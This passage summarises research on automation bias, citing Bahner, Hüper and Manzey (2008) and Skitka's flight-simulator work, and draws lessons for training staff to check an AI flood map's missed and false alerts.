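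Practice with a faulty AI can teach people to check its advice. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser and exposed some of them to its rare failures. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. Training in Skitka's flight simulation reduced commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag).

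Both experiments took place in simulators, and neither shows how long the benefit would last on the job. They suggest that failure training should include floods missing from the map as well as false ones, and should give people a specific task when the map shows no flooding, such as checking the age of the gauge readings every hour. Trainers also have to tell staff how often the AI fails in normal use. Otherwise, someone who has just spent a day with an AI that was wrong in a third of cases may ignore its next correct warning.
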